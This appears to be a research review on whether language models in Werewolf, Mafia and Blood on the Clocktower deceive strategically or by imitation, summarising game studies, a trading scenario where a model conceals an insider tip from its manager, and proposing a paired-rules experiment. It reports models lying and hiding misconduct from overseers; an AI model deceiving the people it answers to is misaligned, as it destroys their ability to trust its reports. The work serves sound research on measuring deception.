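Mittal checked whether the public discussion contained clues. DeepSeek-V3.1 guessed the players' roles from the transcripts and identified the Jester 25.1% of the time. Mittal calls this chance level because there are four roles, but DeepSeek may not have used the four labels equally often. If it had called only one player in ten a Jester, 25.1% would be well above the 10% expected by chance.

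The wolves provide a better test because each knows its partner. For a wolf, a suspicious player who isn't its partner can only be the Jester or an innocent, and helping to exile the Jester loses the game. If two wolves each voted at random among the seven other players typically alive on the first day, at least one would vote for the Jester in 1 − (6/7)² ≈ 27% of games. If they always voted for the same player, this would happen in 1/7, or about 14%, of games.

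DeepSeek's wolves voted for the Jester in 25% of their games and Llama's in 35%, which is close to random voting. GPT-4.1's wolves did so in 65%, a rate too high to come from random mistakes. They evidently favored voting for the Jester, as they would if they had carried over the habit of joining the vote against a suspicious outsider.

Mittal also counts killing the Jester at night as self-sabotage. That seems wrong, because the kill removes a player whose exile would make the wolves lose, and the wolves' prompt says they "CAN eliminate the Jester". The wolves lost the games in which they did this, but GPT-4.1's wolves also lost every game without a Jester, so they were weak players even under the familiar rules.

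Their votes therefore suggest imitation but don't establish it. A model may interpret the warning correctly but fail to apply it to a particular player. An experimenter could pause the game and ask the wolf what happens if the village exiles the Jester, and which player it thinks is the Jester. A wolf that answers both questions correctly and then votes for the Jester has the relevant information but isn't using it to choose its vote.

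Mittal notes that Mafia and a similar game, *Town of Salem*, have long included the Jester, so a model that handled the role well might have learned how from text about those games. All three models are well behind the leading systems of late 2026, which may handle the role better.

### Lessons from earlier games

An agent that improves with experience is adjusting to what works, even if it began by imitating. With lessons, DeepSeek's Jester won seven games instead of three, and Llama's won six instead of four. Mittal concludes that lessons helped these two models and hurt GPT-4.1, but GPT-4.1 won only one fewer game, six instead of seven. Even DeepSeek's improvement is uncertain, because a gap of that size would appear about 18% of the time if the lessons made no difference.

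A larger repeat with GPT-4.1 gave the opposite result. In the first experiment, the Jester always had the same player name. In the repeat, Mittal assigned the roles at random and ran about 30 games per condition. The Jester won 62.5% of games without lessons and 93.3% with them. This improvement is too large to attribute to chance, and is the study's best evidence that a model can get better at a deceptive role through its own experience.

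It is harder to establish what the models learned. One of DeepSeek's lessons is to vote against someone other than the main suspect "to appear wolf-like", but only when this won't look like a villager's vote. The lesson is fairly subtle, though the Jester's prompt already included the instruction to "Act like a bad Werewolf".

Mittal used a word-matching program to find lessons that distinguish between being mistaken for a wolf and being mistaken for something else. The program classed 15.4% of DeepSeek's lessons this way, 4.8% of GPT-4.1's and none of Llama's. Two language models that repeated the task also ranked DeepSeek first and Llama last, but they agreed with the program on individual lessons no more often than by chance. The ranking is weak evidence about how deeply the models reasoned.

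Little of WOLF's result on speakers' own labels carried over to Mittal's Jester games. In WOLF, villagers labelled their own statements deceptive almost as often as wolves did. Mittal also had speakers label their own statements, but villagers called 0–7% of theirs deceptive and wolves 91–100%, depending on the model and whether the Jester had lessons. The cause is unclear because the models, prompts and roles all differed. The new labels separate the two sides much better, but being asked for a label reminds speakers of their role, so a wolf may call a statement deceptive simply because a wolf made it.

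The models also reported different kinds of deception. As the Jester, GPT-4.1 mostly reported distortion, DeepSeek fabrication and Llama misdirection. Each model's style was consistent across roles, which Mittal takes as a sign that the models don't reason about their opponents. But each model labelled its own statements, so one may have called a distortion what another would call a fabrication.

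### Four ways to misread one lie

Suppose the village accuses Raj, a wolf, on the second day. He replies that he is the seer and that Emma is a wolf. After the game, the agent playing Raj says it had planned this claim since the first night.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes four errors researchers could make in interpreting a language model's lie. Shkolnikov tested them with two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, because anyone running an open model can read the probability it gives each answer before it picks one.

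**Deferred commitment** is the error of treating a later report as evidence of an earlier plan. Shkolnikov told the models to secretly choose one of ten options and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was identical in every run, so no run could contain a choice that the others lacked. When the models were later asked which option they had chosen, their answers varied across all ten. But when the prompt stated the secret choice, they assigned that option a probability of about 99.9%.

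Raj's explanation is therefore poor evidence that he had a plan on the first night. A note in his private reasoning that night would be much better. Xu and colleagues relied on the weaker kind of evidence when they suggested that a wolf could explain afterwards why it had posed as a villager.

**Selection misattribution** is the error of assuming that a model favoured whatever it said. Suppose a model gave claiming to be the seer a probability of 20% and a plain denial 80%. Sampling would still produce the claim in one game out of five, and anyone who read only that game would think the model preferred to bluff. Shkolnikov showed, using simple questions about an equipment log, that sampling sometimes produced the false answer even when a model favoured the true one.

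Replaying Raj's turn many times would show how often the agent makes the claim, but a low rate would not necessarily mean the claim was an accident. Good poker players bluff only some of the time, because opponents would stop believing them if they always bluffed. The same may be true of wolves, so ranking the possible answers by probability can't show on its own whether a bluff is strategic.

**Utility misattribution** is the error of assuming that a model favours a false statement because it will mislead someone. Raj's agent may favour the claim because accused players in forum games often make it. An experimenter could replay the turn with the real seer's identity already proved to everyone. The claim can then no longer fool anybody, so an agent that makes it just as often isn't responding to whether it would mislead anyone.

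**Emergence misattribution** is the error of assuming that the model invented the tactic. Raj's agent may choose the claim because it will mislead the village and still have got the idea from a prompt or from human games. Shkolnikov compares this to a person reading out a misleading script that somebody else wrote. If Raj's prompt told the agent to pretend to be the seer, as Nakamori and colleagues told their wolves, we would know where the idea came from. Without such an instruction, it could still have come from the training text.

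### What the listener knows and what a lie earns

Shkolnikov also ran experiments on the last two errors, using a scenario from an earlier study of deception. The model plays Alpha, a trading system that has traded on a confidential tip about a merger. Alpha's manager, Amy, asks whether it knew about the merger before the announcement. Shkolnikov measured how strongly the model favoured concealing the tip:

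preference for concealment = P(conceal) / (P(conceal) + P(admit))

If a model gives the concealing answer a probability of 0.3 and the truthful one 0.5, its preference for concealment is 0.3 / 0.8 = 37.5%. The table shows, in percentage points, how several changes affected this preference. The two middle rows are for questions whose truthful answer was "yes".

| Change to the prompt | Gemma | Qwen |
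|---|---|---|
| Amy doesn't know about the tip, instead of knowing already | +33 | +13 |
| Alpha's goal is to maximise returns, and concealment keeps the gains | +12 | +9 |
| Alpha's goal is to maximise returns, and concealment loses the gains | +3 | +4 |
| The prompt supplies a concealing tactic as well as a goal | +48 | +24 |

The first result is the strongest evidence that these models respond to what a lie can achieve. The models concealed more when they could still fool Amy, even though the trade was the same in both conditions and the answer had no effect on Alpha's gains.

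The size of the effect depended heavily on the wording of the question, but its direction did not change. When the truthful answer was "yes", Amy's ignorance raised concealment by 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen. When the truthful answer was "no", as with "Was the merger unknown to you until it was announced publicly?", it raised concealment by 8 points in Gemma and 1 in Qwen. Shkolnikov's follow-up experiment on how to describe Amy's knowledge was inconclusive.

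The results on payoffs look more like imitation. An agent that wants to maximise returns should conceal less when concealment costs it money, but giving the models that goal still raised concealment slightly. Perhaps the description of a profit-seeking trader suggests a secretive character, whatever the payoffs. However, the models did poorly on questions about which answer would cost money, so, as with the Jester, they may have failed to follow the payoffs only because they misunderstood them.

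In another variant, Shkolnikov told the models that Alpha's gains were fictional and that the experiment scored the model's own performance separately. The model's score changed concealment by about 6 points in Gemma and 11 in Qwen, compared with 1 and 3 for Alpha's gains. Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory, partly because a point of score and a trading profit are not equal stakes. The result still suggests that studies of Werewolf should report whether the prompt includes any reward for the model beyond the wolf's victory.

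In the last experiment, one prompt gave Alpha the goal of keeping its gains and the information that naming the source would forfeit them. Another added the tactic of attributing the trade to public analysis and leaving out the source. Adding the tactic raised concealment by 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. The effect persisted, at 36 points in Gemma and 29 in Qwen, when the models reasoned before answering and Shkolnikov removed any reasoning that gave away the answer.

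The models may still have been able to devise the tactic themselves. The added sentence also in effect tells them to conceal, and a model could realise that concealment would help it but answer honestly unless told otherwise. The lesson for Werewolf is that a prompt that names a tactic can produce far more deception than one that only gives a goal.

### Two plots in Clocktower

The best evidence of strategic deception comes from much newer models. Patel, whose Blood on the Clocktower ratings rank GPT-6 Astra first, also describes two of the plots that models carried out in the game.

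In the first, GPT-6 Astra ran the evil team against Claude Opus 5.5. Harper, the Demon, was posing as the Investigator, a good role that is told who the Demon's helpers, or minions, might be. One minion was the Baron, whose power takes effect before play begins and so no longer depended on the Baron staying alive. The Baron privately proposed that Harper expose it: "I'm expendable, especially if an Undertaker can see Baron and bolster Harper."

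Harper accused the Baron, and the village executed it. The Undertaker, who learns the role of an executed player, confirmed the accusation. The good team then trusted Harper, who kept killing its members until evil won.

The plan is very close to published human advice. The Blood on the Clocktower Wiki's *Investigator* page recommends it to a Demon posing as the Investigator: "telling the good team an actual Minion can make you look extremely trustworthy". It adds that support from the Undertaker helps. The wiki also advises the Baron to "Be a patsy", because the Baron's execution gives the Demon another day of safety. The agents may therefore have known the whole plan in advance. They still had to notice that it suited their roles, agree on it in private and carry it out.

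In the second plot, Claude Opus 5.5 played evil against Claude Opus 4.6. The village had correctly identified Jules as the Demon. One of the minions would become the new Demon if Jules died, and she noted in her private reasoning that the village would have no way to know. She joined the calls for his execution.

She also laid a trap for Harper, who was the Saint, a good player whose execution makes the good team lose at once. She argued that if the game continued after Jules died, Harper must have been lying about being the Saint, so the village should execute Harper next. Harper agreed, expecting Jules's death to end the game, and Jules used his last words to support the plan.

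Part of this plot also has a human source. The Blood on the Clocktower Wiki's *Player Strategy* page tells minions never to vote for their own Demon unless there is a backup such as the Scarlet Woman, a minion who can take over the role. Its advice for evil players doesn't include the trap for the Saint. Human players may well have described that trap elsewhere, but a single memorised tip would hardly be enough, because the minion had to connect her own power, the Saint's weakness and what the village would infer from the game continuing.

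Both plots also avoid the problem of deferred commitment, because the private message and the private reasoning came before the executions. The researcher didn't need to ask the agents afterwards what they had intended.

Patel chose these episodes from 386 games because they were striking. They show that current models can carry out such plans, but not how often models try them or how often the attempts fail. A plot that succeeded in only 1% of games would still give Patel about four examples to choose from.

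Clocktower Radio, another benchmark for the same game, has a *Game Detail* page with a log that includes the players' private reasoning. With enough complete logs of this kind, a researcher could count how often Demons posing as the Investigator exposed each minion. An agent that understands the tactic should expose a Baron more often than a Poisoner, because a Poisoner can keep corrupting other players' information while it lives.

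### A matter of degree

The Clocktower plots are hard to classify as either strategy or imitation. The minion's offer to die resembles the wiki's advice, but it also suited a game in which the Baron's power was spent and an Undertaker might be in play. People learn tactics from guides too, and we still credit them with strategy when they use those tactics at the right moment.

Shkolnikov sets a stricter standard for saying that a model itself originated a deceptive goal or strategy, and knows of no experiment that meets it. Such an experiment is hard to imagine, since everything a model does depends on its training and its input. For Werewolf, it is more useful to ask how much an agent's use of a tactic changes when the tactic's value changes.

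Even that does not fully separate strategy from imitation. Stories also contain characters who confess once the listener knows the truth, so a model could have learned from them to lie less to a well-informed Amy. But the more varied and unfamiliar the changes an agent adapts to, the less plausible it is that the agent has learned an example of each.

### A Werewolf experiment with paired rules

An experimenter could measure the degree by starting from saved games in which the village has just accused a wolf and the real seer has not come forward. The prompt would state the rules and the wolves' goal but give no tactics. The experimenter would then add one of four rules and have the wolf make its next statement.

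| Added rule | Best response for the wolf |
|---|---|
| The moderator checks every seer claim and announces the result before the vote. | Don't falsely claim to be the seer |
| The moderator checks every seer claim and announces the result after the game. | Play as usual |
| The village cannot exile a player who has confessed to being a wolf. | Confess |
| The village can exile a player who has confessed to being a wolf. | Don't confess |

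The two rules in each pair mention the same actions in nearly the same words, so a difference in play should come from the consequences. The first pair tests whether a wolf drops a familiar lie when the lie becomes harmful. The second tests whether a wolf adopts a move that human guides warn against when that move protects the wolf. A newly designed game such as LieCraft would offer fewer familiar tactics to copy, but also fewer habits to test.

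The game's record shows which seer claims are false. For the first pair, the measure of adaptation would be

1 − (rate of false claims with the result before the vote / rate with the result after the game).

If wolves falsely claim to be the seer in 40% of statements when the result comes after the game and 10% when it comes before the vote, the score is 1 − 10/40 = 0.75. A score of 0 means the rule made no difference, and 1 means the wolves stopped making the claim. The measure works only for models that make the claim fairly often when the result comes after the game. For confessions, the experimenter could subtract the rate under the fourth rule from the rate under the third.

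To separate habit from misunderstanding, the experimenter would also ask a copy of each agent what would happen if it made the claim or confessed, so that the answer could not influence the original's statement. If the copy answers correctly but the original still makes the harmful claim, misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation. Each rule would also need to be tested in several wordings, because Shkolnikov's results changed so much with the phrasing of a question.

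The experiment would need only about 80 saved games per rule, with one statement from each, to detect a fall in false claims from 40% to 20%. Human players should respond to the same saved games, because people also carry habits from one version of a game to another. If experienced players scored 0.8, a model that scored 0.75 would be adapting about as well as they do.
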